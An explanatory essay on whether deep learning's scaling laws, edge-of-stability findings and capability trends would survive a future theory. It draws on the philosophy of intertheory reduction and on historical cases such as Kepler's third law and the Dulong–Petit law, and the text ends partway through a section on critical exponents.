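# Will Deep Learning's Scaling Laws and Capability Trends Survive a Better Theory?

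## What are the empirical regularities of deep learning, and what would it mean for one to survive?

Deep learning is the method behind most current AI. It trains a neural network, which is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers step by step until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Researchers have measured regularities in this process. The best known are the scaling laws, which are fitted formulas, usually power laws, for how a network's error falls as the network, its training data and the computation used to train it grow.

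Laboratories plan with these formulas because trial and error is impractical for very large models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, pointed out that a developer can typically train such a model only once, and so must choose its size and settings beforehand. The consequences of a poor choice have since grown. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), drawing on estimates by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI, reckoned that a single run of 10^27 arithmetic operations would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

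Nobody can yet derive such a formula for a real language model from first principles. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about a theory, but they write that we still do not know why error falls as a power law or what sets the power. Researchers can record every number inside a network at every moment of its training, and they wrote the rule that changes those numbers. The derivation is still hard because billions of numbers interact with each other and with data whose structure no one can describe simply.

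### Training, loss and the standard formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is large if the model gave the actual next token a low probability. In training, a computer works out which way to move each of the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error, moves them all a little, and repeats this on fresh text. Loss is the average error on text the model was not trained on. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

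Their formula for the loss has become the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Their sum is the reducible loss. The coefficients A and B scale the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five values come from fitting the formula to finished training runs.

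*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports the values E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, these give a size penalty of 0.357 and a data penalty of 0.356. The loss is then 2.53, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among twelve or thirteen equally likely tokens. Making the model and the data each ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute. It reduces the penalties to 0.160 and 0.153 and the loss to 2.13, equivalent to a choice among eight or nine tokens. This hundredfold increase in compute removes 56 percent of the reducible loss, and the next would remove about 56 percent of what is left.

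The two penalties are nearly equal because 20 tokens per parameter is close to the compute-optimal ratio on this fit, the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Training a larger model on less text with the same compute would reduce the first penalty but increase the second by more.

### Four kinds of regularity

Formulas like this one are called loss laws, and they have the best record of prediction. The Marin team, which develops open models, recently trained a series of small models with a fixed recipe and registered a forecast for a much larger one before training it. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. The large model used the same recipe as the small ones, so the result supports extrapolating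 to a larger scale but doesn't test whether the forecast would hold under a different method.

Other regularities concern what happens inside a network while it trains. One is the edge of stability. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape whose coordinates are the parameters and whose height is the loss. Sharpness is the curvature of this landscape in its most curved direction (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). The learning rate, η, scales the length of each step. In a valley shaped like a parabola with curvature a, each step multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.01 and a curvature of 150, that factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands further up the opposite side. The steps converge on the bottom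 if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 200 here, and diverge if it is above.

Optimization textbooks therefore advise keeping sharpness well below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set, and found that sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. In a run with η = 0.01, the steps began to swing back and forth with growing amplitude once sharpness passed the threshold of 200, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. On a parabola the loss would have kept growing, but in the network it began to fall again, unevenly. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through another run, sharpness immediately began to climb and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

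As Simon and colleagues recount, later work traced the levelling-off of sharpness to higher-order terms in the loss, which push the network toward flatter regions whenever the oscillations grow. But there is still no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle.

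People want models that can write programs or solve problems, and loss measures that ability only indirectly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for recent models. (OpenAI measures these on its own code, so they are not comparable with the 2.53 above.) Pachocki adds that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. However, Krajewski and colleagues' *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2026) fitted a scaling law to benchmark accuracy itself, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and used it to predict models with up to 6.7 times the training budget. Such a link holds only while the rest of the training stays the same. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 have nearly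 the same loss, around 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, according to figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by reward, which can raise ability a great deal without changing that loss.

Capability trends, finally, are curves of scores against calendar time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the best-known one, by the evaluation group METR. It tracks the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with an uncertainty of 5 to 66 hours. Calendar time stands in for budgets, chips and research effort rather than any property of a network,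 so the curve can bend when these change. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Five things that could survive

Whether a given regularity would survive a good theory of deep learning depends on what one means by the regularity, and some parts of it can survive when others don't.

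No theory will change the losses already measured, such as those of the more than 400 models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. The record of those losses can still be imperfect. Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover 245 of the runs from the colours of dots in a published chart, which gives each loss only to within about 0.01. They could not explain why five of those runs, all with very few tokens for their model size, had oddly high losses.

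The form of the equation is less secure, since many curves can pass near the same points. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the 245 runs with kernel regression and with a neural network, two flexible methods that do not presuppose the standard formula. Both predicted held-out runs better than the formula did, but they agreed fairly well with it on how to divide compute between model and data. A formula can therefore be less accurate than a rival and still serve most of the purposes people used it for. The same equation can also describe models outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted it to models of particle jets, the sprays of debris from collisions in physics experiments. It worked there, but the size exponent was 0.225, compared with 0.34 in the language-model fit, and the data could not pin down the floor.

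The fitted values have already changed once without any new theory. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the same equation as Hoffmann and colleagues to much of the same data and got different values, because the fitting software in the original study had stopped before it reached the best fit. The losses below come from applying the formula with each set of values to the worked case above.

| Fit | Floor E | Loss at 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Loss at 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute |
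|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 2.531 | 2.106 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 2.530 | 2.131 | about 20 |

Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. The two fits predict nearly identical losses for the smaller model in the table and differ by about one percent for the larger. But their recommendations for allocating a large compute budget differ by a factor of more than three. (Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter, in line with two other estimation methods in the same paper, so the faulty values did little harm there.) Accurate loss predictions are therefore weak evidence that the individual fitted values are right. Researchers in other fields seem comfortable with this. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry*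 (2025) describes the exact values as disputed and the laws as a crucial foundation in the same sentence.

A law also has a domain of validity, the range of systems and scales within which it holds to a stated accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, so even Chinchilla, which is larger, was an extrapolation. Researchers disagree about the lower end of the range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found laws built from small models unreliable, but is more hopeful itself. It finds that with rigorous tuning the laws appear even at a few million parameters, though they have to be extrapolated with care. The five outlying runs in the Chinchilla data may mark another limit, since the formula fits badly when a model has less than half a token of training text per parameter. The domain is the part of a law that a theory is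 most likely to change, because a fit to past runs gives no reason for the law to stop holding at any particular point.

The explanation of a scaling law is separate from both the measurements and the curve fitted to them. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted each term of their equation, with E as the entropy of natural text, but they still had to get the values from measurements. Several explanations of the exponents compete, some based on the structure of the data and others on the network and its training. Most of them could turn out to be wrong without changing the recorded losses or making the fitted curve less useful.

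### Three ways a new theory can matter

A theory can change how people state a law, where they trust it, and what they build next, but not what past networks did. The edge of stability provides examples of the first two changes.

The original law describes sharpness under plain gradient descent. Developers of language models mostly use Adam, an optimizer that averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each parameter separately. Under Adam, ordinary sharpness need not settle and can keep rising, so the law, taken literally, fails. The regularity still holds for preconditioned sharpness, the curvature after Adam's rescaling, which settles at (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is the weight Adam gives to past gradients. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) presents this threshold and credits it to 2022 work by Cohen and others. When β₁ is zero and there is no rescaling,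 the threshold reduces to 2/η, the value for plain gradient descent. At β₁ = 0.9, a common setting, it is 19 times that value.

Better variables can also make a law testable where it was not. Computing sharpness exactly takes so much compute that most studies had stopped at around 10 million parameters. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead used a related measure, 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. This takes five or six evaluations of the model, which let them follow the rise of sharpness in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

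A theory can show where a law stops holding. Real training uses small random batches of data, and Cohen and colleagues had already seen that sharpness does not level off at any fixed value in that case. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explained why 2/η is the wrong threshold there. Curvature varies from batch to batch, and this variation shifts the point at which steps become unstable. They defined the edge to account for this, then tested for it in more than 3,000 snapshots from over 100 language-model training runs, the largest with 787 million parameters. At each snapshot they replaced the true landscape with a simple curved approximation and simulated training on it at various learning rates. At many snapshots the simulation became unstable as soon as the learning rate went slightly above the one in use, which is what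 being at the edge means. This behavior largely vanished when the batch size fell below a threshold that differed between datasets, and after a sufficiently large cut in the learning rate it did not return for the rest of the run.

Finally, a theory can let people build systems to which an old law does not apply. In networks set up the standard way, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider (has more units per layer). By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists worked out how the starting values and learning rates must change with width for the network to keep learning useful internal features. The resulting recipe is called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which transformers (the usual architecture of language models) of many widths, set up under μP, all have nearly the same best learning rate. A laboratory can therefore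 find that rate on a narrow, cheap model and use it on a wide one. The mathematics describes the infinite limit and does not fully explain how well the recipe works at practical widths. The old rule still holds for networks set up the standard way, but laboratories that have switched to μP no longer have to plan around it.

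## When does an old law follow, approximately, from a new theory?

The stability threshold for Adam contains the older threshold for plain gradient descent as an exact special case. Few laws survive a change of theory this neatly. Usually a new theory yields something close to the old law under certain conditions, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about how close it must be. They call the relation reduction, and they say that the old theory reduces to the new one. (Physicists tend to use the verb the other way round, so that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics at low speed.)

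### From deduction to approximation

The classic account is Ernest Nagel's, from 1949 and 1961. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* presents it, an old law reduces to a new theory if it follows logically from that theory, with the help of bridge principles where the two use different vocabularies. For example, deriving the gas laws from the mechanics of molecules requires a bridge principle that links temperature, a term the mechanics lacks, to the molecules' average kinetic energy. Deduction preserves truth, so anyone who accepts the new theory, the bridge principles and any auxiliary assumptions must also accept the old law, and is justified in continuing to use it.

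But new theories usually contradict old laws. Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that Kepler's laws of planetary motion cannot be exactly true if the planets also attract one another, as Newton's theory implies. Paul Feyerabend and others used the same objection against Nagel in the 1960s. The standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, is Galileo's law that a body near the ground falls with constant acceleration. In Newton's theory the acceleration depends on the distance from the earth's centre, so it increases slightly as the body falls. The two statements are inconsistent, so Galileo's law cannot be deduced from any consistent set of premises that includes Newton's theory.

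Kenneth Schaffner proposed in 1967 that a corrected version of the old law follows from the new theory. The corrected version must predict better than the original in almost all cases, and show why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. It must also be strongly analogous to the original, for example by giving nearly the same numbers. Newton's theory corrects Galileo's law in this way. At height h, acceleration is lower than at the surface by a fraction of about 2h/R, where R is the earth's radius. At 100 metres the difference is 0.003 percent, far too small for Galileo to have noticed. At 400 kilometres, roughly the height of the International Space Station, it is 11 percent.

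Nagel accepted in 1970 that a reduction could use approximations as auxiliary assumptions. Critics of Schaffner's version have complained that "strongly analogous" is too vague to separate good reductions from bad ones. That complaint seems fair as long as nobody defines the phrase numerically.

One might instead drop derivation and require only that the new theory explain every observation the old one explained, as John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1956. The oxygen theory of combustion meets this requirement for the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. But the oxygen theory's success is no reason to keep predicting with phlogiston, because nothing connects the structures of the two theories. Similarly, a new theory of deep learning might explain every recorded loss without giving any reason to trust the fitted scaling law for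 the next model.

In 1973 Thomas Nickles pointed out that philosophers and physicists had been using the word "reduction" for two different relations. Reduction by explanation connects theories that describe the same things at different levels, such as thermodynamics and molecular mechanics, and Nagel's model suits it best. Reduction by a limit connects a theory to its successor by letting some quantity in the new theory become very small or very large, which recovers the old theory. This second kind justifies the old theory's past success and can guide people still constructing the new one. Deriving scaling laws from the way individual parameters change in training would be a reduction by explanation, while recovering today's two-term formula from a later, more accurate one would be a reduction by a limit.

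### What a limit must come with

Special relativity provides the textbook case. A body of mass m moving at speed v has energy γmc², where c is the speed of light and

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

Multiplying through by mc² gives mc² + ½mv² plus smaller terms. The first term is the rest energy, which does not depend on speed, and the second is the Newtonian kinetic energy. Physicists say that Newtonian mechanics is the limit of relativity as v/c goes to zero, but Rosaler objects in *Local Reduction in Physics* that this is false if taken literally. Since c is fixed, v/c reaches zero only when v does, so the limit is a theory in which nothing moves. Newton's formula for kinetic energy comes from the first correction to that limit.

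A limit also leaves open whether the two theories agree closely enough, and for long enough, to be of use. Rosaler therefore starts from how well the old model works. Suppose it tracks a real system to within an error δ, over a time τ, from some range of starting states. The new model then needs a bridge function B, which converts its states into states of the old model, such that

|B(new model's state at time t) − old model's state at time t| < 2δ

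for every t up to τ and every starting state in the range. The bound is 2δ because each model may miss the true behavior by as much as δ, in opposite directions.

The Marin team's forecast, for example, came within 0.2 percent of the final loss, so a new theory that did at least as well would have to agree with the forecast to within about 0.4 percent for that recipe and scale. The new theory would not have to agree with the old formula at scales where that formula has never worked.

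It also helps to have a small parameter, a quantity that shows how the error grows with distance from the limit. With this parameter included, a usable approximate reduction has four ingredients, which are worked out here for the two examples from physics.

| | Galileo's law from Newton's theory | Newtonian kinetic energy from relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping of variables | Galileo's constant is Newton's acceleration at the surface | Kinetic energy is total energy minus mc² |
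| Small parameter | h/R | (v/c)² |
| Relative error | About 2h/R | About ¾(v/c)² |
| Domain for an error below 0.1 percent | Heights up to about 3 km, without air resistance | Speeds up to about 11,000 km per second |

Showing that the new theory covers everything the old one got right takes observation as well as mathematics. Rosaler's *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation* gives the example of an alpha particle in a magnetic field. The quantum model reproduces the classical path until the particle's wave packet has spread too much to ignore, and we can calculate how long that takes. But only observation can show how long the classical path matches the real particle's. If the match lasted longer than the calculated time, the quantum model would fail to cover one of the classical model's successes.

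Physicists routinely use a newer theory to work out where an older one breaks down. Rosaler attributes their confidence to a large body of data in which older theories failed where the newer ones implied they would. A theory of deep learning that put an upper limit on some scaling law would need a similar record before anyone could rely on the limit.

A law can also need different derivations for different systems. A weight on a spring and an electric charge moving through a uniformly charged ball can follow the same classical equation. The classical force law appears directly in the quantum model of the charge, but the spring's force law has to be derived from the behavior of its atoms. The standard loss formula fits both models of text and models of particle jets, and it could likewise hold for different reasons in the two cases.

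### Regular and singular limits

The low-speed limit of relativity is regular, because the relativistic quantities approach their limiting values smoothly. In a singular limit, behavior at the limit differs in kind from behavior on the way there. A simple example is the equation

εx² + x − 1 = 0

With ε = 0.01, the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has the solutions 0.990 and −100.99. As ε shrinks toward zero, the first solution approaches 1 and the second goes to minus infinity. At ε = 0 the equation becomes x − 1 = 0, which has only one solution, so setting ε to zero at the start misses the second solution entirely.

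Phase transitions, such as the boiling of water, are the most discussed case in physics. Thermodynamics describes them with a jump in a derivative of the free energy. In statistical mechanics, which starts from molecules, that derivative is continuous for any finite number of molecules. The jump appears only when the number is infinite. The philosopher Robert Batterman concludes that the thermodynamic description doesn't reduce to the statistical one here. Many others reply that large finite systems behave almost as the infinite one does.

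The function tanh(Nx) illustrates both sides' points. For every finite N it is a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1, and as N goes to infinity it becomes a sudden step at x = 0. With N at 10²³, about the number of molecules in a few grams of water, no instrument could distinguish the curve from the step. Yet however large N is, the curve's value at x = 1/N is about 0.76, while the step's is 1. The finite system does approximate the limit, but an error bound has to leave out a strip around the jump, which narrows as N grows.

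Batterman extends the argument to universality. Fluids and magnets have different makeups but share exponents near certain phase transitions, and physicists explain this with a method that relies on the infinite limit. Here too, several philosophers have replied that finite systems are enough to explain it. If different neural networks turn out to share exponents, the same dispute will arise about them.

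### What abandoned theories imply about laws

So far we have assumed that the new theory is known. Deep learning doesn't have one yet, and the best evidence about what such a theory might overturn comes from earlier changes of theory. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed successful theories that were later abandoned, including the caloric theory of heat and the ether theories of light. Such cases are the basis for the pessimistic induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes this as an argument that our best current theories will probably be abandoned too, and that we should therefore not believe them.

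The pessimistic induction is an argument against trusting accounts of what lies behind the phenomena. Scientists gave up caloric and the ether but kept many of the equations that went with them. The induction therefore counts more heavily against the competing explanations of scaling exponents than against the fitted formulas. How far we can justifiably extrapolate a formula to untested conditions depends on which reply to the induction we accept.

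Bas van Fraassen held that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true, including things no one has observed yet. Accepting a scaling law in this sense therefore means relying on it at scales beyond the data, but van Fraassen's position gives no special reason to think it will hold there. He explained the success of science by pointing out that scientists dropped the theories that failed. That explains why the surviving formulas did well on past tests, but it gives no assurance that they will pass a new kind of test.

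John Worrall's 1989 reply supports a stronger conclusion. When physicists replaced Fresnel's elastic ether with Maxwell's electromagnetic field, they gave up Fresnel's picture of light but kept the mathematical structure, although Schaffner used Fresnel's laws as an example of laws that needed correcting before they would follow from Maxwell's theory. If structure tends to survive, we can expect a well-tested equation to keep holding at least approximately, under new conditions as well as old. Stemeroff (2022) adds that the structure must be at least partly responsible for the theory's success, because otherwise scientists may have kept it merely for convenience. The standard loss formula may not meet this condition. More flexible methods outperform it on held-out Chinchilla runs, so its success may owe little to its particular form.

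Kyle Stanford's 2006 challenge is a more cautious successor to Laudan's. He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without having thought of a serious alternative that later replaced it, so they are probably in the same position now. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* describes the argument as applying to the most fundamental domains of inquiry. A fitted curve is not a fundamental theory, and the argument barely applies to it within the range of its data. The argument applies more strongly to extrapolation, because a formula that nobody has thought of could agree with the present one on every model trained so far and differ from it at a hundred times the compute.

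None of these positions quantifies how much less to trust a law as one moves further from the data. An approximate reduction can do so through its small parameter, but only after someone has found the new theory.

### Variables that carry over

Some guarantees may be available in advance, though they concern variables rather than laws. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one model's concepts must be recoverable from another's. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have models that give the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observations through latents, quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Alice's latents may look nothing like Bob's, but she wants to be sure that his will contain enough information to work out hers, whatever latents he uses.

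The theorem assumes that each agent's latent satisfies a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation, which means that X₁ carries no further information about X₂ once one knows the latent. They prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that one can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any moderately large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent once one knows it.

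The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's latent is part of what they have in common, since each determines it, so Bob's latent must determine it too. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. His latent determines Alice's under both choices only if hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

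Exact natural latents are rare, so the approximate version matters more. Let ε_med measure how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given Bob's latent, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂, both in bits. Bob's latent then leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then 1,000 times more. The median result is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, and it is usually the same in both batches. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The batches are exactly independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero and knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

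Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use these conditions to check whether their concepts will carry over into future theories. One could test a scaling exponent, rounded to the precision that matters, by dividing the training runs of one family of models into two groups and fitting the formula to each. If each group alone determines the rounded exponent, a later theory will also determine it, at least approximately, provided the theory makes the same predictions for those runs and its variables explain whatever connects the two groups. Runs on a new architecture belong to neither group, so the theorem does not cover them.

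### Infinite networks

Theorists of deep learning already use limits much as physicists do. To avoid tracking every parameter, they let the number of units in each layer go to infinity and study the population of units as a whole. The μP recipe came out of this work. But a network can have more than one infinite-width limit, and Simon and colleagues explain that these limits differ in how fast the starting weights shrink as the network widens.

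In what theorists call the lazy regime, the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width as a network gets wider. Each weight then barely moves in training, but together these small movements change the output a lot. The network behaves as a linear function of its parameters, so theorists can solve its equations. But its internal features don't change during training, and the wide-network limit often overestimates how much data a network needs. In the rich regime, the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/width instead, so the weights have to move further to compensate, and the network learns new features.

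A finite network can resemble either limit. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 units learns to imitate one with three units. When the experimenters multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three directions that define the target. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, as in the lazy limit, although the loss still fell. Anyone who derives a law in the lazy limit therefore has to show that the networks of interest are in the lazy regime, which their size alone does not establish.

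The infinite-depth limit similarly depends on how each layer's contribution is scaled. If the contribution is proportional to 1/depth, the signal changes smoothly as it passes through the network, whereas with 1/√depth it moves as if pushed at random. Transformers scaled in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

Most of this work rests on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Numerical solutions of differential equations are a similar case. To compute how heat spreads through a metal bar, an engineer divides the bar into short segments, and the result gets closer to the true solution as the segments get shorter. A network's width and depth would correspond to the number of segments. On this hypothesis, finite size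 typically makes a network perform worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, time, memory and compute. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that one could not get in any other way. No one has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the most obvious limit removes the law that a theory of scaling most needs to explain, which is how loss falls as models grow. With infinitely many parameters and a fixed amount of data, a network can fit every training example perfectly, and there is no model size left to vary. In the standard formula, if the data stay at 20 billion tokens while N grows without bound, the size penalty A/N^α disappears, leaving a constant loss of 2.17 on the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. The exponent α describes how networks approach the limit, so it is absent from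 the limit itself, just as kinetic energy was absent from the literal low-speed limit of relativity.

Theorists can get it back by calculating the corrections due to finite size, or by letting size and data go to infinity together. The result can depend heavily on how the limits are taken. The expression N/(N + D) tends to 1 if N goes to infinity first and to 0 if D does, but it stays at 1/21 if D is always 20N. Simon and colleagues think a joint limit is probably necessary for a theory of compute-optimal training, in which data grow in proportion to parameters. Neither penalty dominates in that limit. In the worked case from the Chinchilla fit, the two stayed nearly equal when size and data both increased tenfold.

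If finite networks are discretizations, a size exponent is a rate of convergence, like those mathematicians calculate for numerical methods. Such rates depend on both the method and the problem. For example, doubling the number of intervals used to estimate the area under a smooth curve cuts the trapezoid rule's error to about a quarter. It cuts the error of Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas instead of straight lines, to about a sixteenth.

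## Which empirical laws in other sciences outlived the theories around them?

Older sciences have changed theories several times, so we can check what happened to their empirical laws. Some survived almost unchanged. Others failed or turned out to hold over a narrower range than people had assumed.

### Kepler's third law

Johannes Kepler announced in 1619 that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the sun. He thought that the turning sun swept the planets around with a force akin to magnetism. Newton's theory of gravity replaced that picture, and in Newton's theory the rule becomes

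T² = 4π²a³ / G(M + m)

where T is the period, a the mean distance, G the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass and m the planet's. Kepler's version leaves out m.

Jupiter is heavy enough for the difference to matter. *Characteristics of Jupiter*, a table from the French celestial mechanics institute IMCCE, lists Jupiter as 5.2026 times as far from the sun as the earth is, with 1/1047.57 of the sun's mass. From these figures, Kepler's version gives a period of 4,334.4 days and Newton's gives 4,332.3. The observed period is 4,332.6 days, so the mass term cuts the error from 1.8 days to about six hours over an orbit of nearly twelve years.

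Observers of the time could not have found this correction from their measurements alone. In *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Newton multiplied the distance calculated from a planet's period by the cube root of (M + m)/M, where M is the Sun's mass and m is the planet's. This increases Jupiter's distance by 0.03 percent. The observed distances for Jupiter that Newton quotes from Kepler and the French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau differ by 0.55 percent (online text, *Principia Bk3 to Prop 15*).

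The exponent also held for Jupiter's moons. James Pound's telescope measurements, which Newton used, put the fourth moon 1.759 times as far from Jupiter as the third. The moons' periods are 16.69 and 7.15 days, from which Kepler's rule also gives 1.759. The coefficient is different for the moons because they circle Jupiter instead of the sun. Kepler could not explain the coefficient, but in Newton's theory it depends on the mass of the central body. Newton used it to calculate that the sun is 1,067 times as massive as Jupiter, which is within two percent of the modern figure.

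*Revisiting the mathematical synthesis of the laws of Kepler and Galileo* (2014) points out that Newton's theory also accounts for planets' departures from Kepler's laws. For example, Newton calculated that Jupiter, when it passes Saturn, pulls on it with 1/211 of the sun's force, which disturbed Saturn's orbit enough to puzzle astronomers. In *Classical Implications of the Minimal Length Uncertainty Relation*, Benczik, Chang and colleagues (2002) list how far a³/T² departs from Kepler's constant value. The departure is a few parts in a million for the earth and about one part in a thousand for Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune. They attribute these departures to the planets' pulls on one another, although Jupiter's own mass accounts for most of its departure. Uranus and Neptune have only about a twentieth of Jupiter's mass, so their departures must have another cause.

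The rule seems to fail in the outer parts of galaxies. If visible stars supplied all the gravity there, the square of the orbital speed would fall in proportion to 1/distance, but it levels off instead. Most astronomers conclude that galaxies contain unseen matter. A rival proposal, which Benczik and colleagues also describe, changes Newton's second law at accelerations below about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Newton himself advised treating laws drawn from observation as "accurately or very nearly true" until new observations refined them or revealed exceptions.

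### The heat capacity of solids

Pierre Louis Dulong and Alexis Thérèse Petit reported in 1819 that thirteen solid elements, mostly metals, need nearly the same amount of heat per atom to warm by one degree. In modern units this is 24.9 joules per degree per mole of atoms, or 3R, where R is the gas constant. At room temperature copper needs 24.4 and lead 26.7, but diamond needs only about 6.1.

In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann derived the law from classical mechanics. Each atom in a solid vibrates in three directions, and each direction contributes R to the molar heat capacity. The result does not depend on temperature, so the law should have held for every solid at every temperature, and classical physics could not explain why diamond deviated from it.

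Einstein supplied one in 1907 by assuming that a vibrating atom can take up energy only in steps of a fixed size. The heat capacity is then

C = 3R (θ/T)² e^(θ/T) / (e^(θ/T) − 1)²

where T is the absolute temperature and θ is a temperature proportional to the frequency of vibration. If θ/T is large, most atoms cannot take up even one step, and the solid absorbs little heat. Carbon atoms are light and diamond's bonds are stiff, so θ is about 1,320 kelvin. At a room temperature of 298 kelvin the formula gives 24 percent of 3R, or 6.0 joules per degree, close to the measured value.

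When θ/T is small, the formula reduces to C ≈ 3R(1 − θ²/12T²), so Dulong and Petit's law is accurate to within one percent at temperatures above roughly 2.9θ. Lead has a θ below 100 kelvin, so the law is that accurate at room temperature. Diamond would have to be heated to about 3,800 kelvin, but at ordinary pressure it turns to graphite well below that temperature.

Einstein's formula also needed correction. It assigns every atom the same frequency, so the heat capacities it gives fall too fast near absolute zero. In 1912 Peter Debye used a range of frequencies instead, which makes the heat capacity proportional to T³ at low temperatures. His theory has the same limit of 3R at high temperatures, so the Dulong–Petit law still holds where it already worked.

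Dulong and Petit tested thirteen elements but did not vary θ/T, the quantity that limits their law. Nearly all the elements had a low θ/T at room temperature, so the thirteen tests were not independent. Testing another metal would have added little, but measuring diamond was enough to show that the law had a limit.

### Critical exponents

In the previous two cases, the new theory kept an old law and corrected it. Measurements of critical exponents contradicted the accepted theory for decades before a better theory explained them.

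As a liquid and its vapour are heated in a sealed container, the liquid expands and the vapour gets denser, until they reach the same density at the critical temperature T_c. Just below T_c, the difference in density is proportional to a power of t = 1 − T/T_c, the fractional distance below the critical temperature. Johannes van der Waals's equation of 1873 implies a power of 1/2, as do other mean-field theories, which treat each molecule as if it were affected only by the average effect of all the others.

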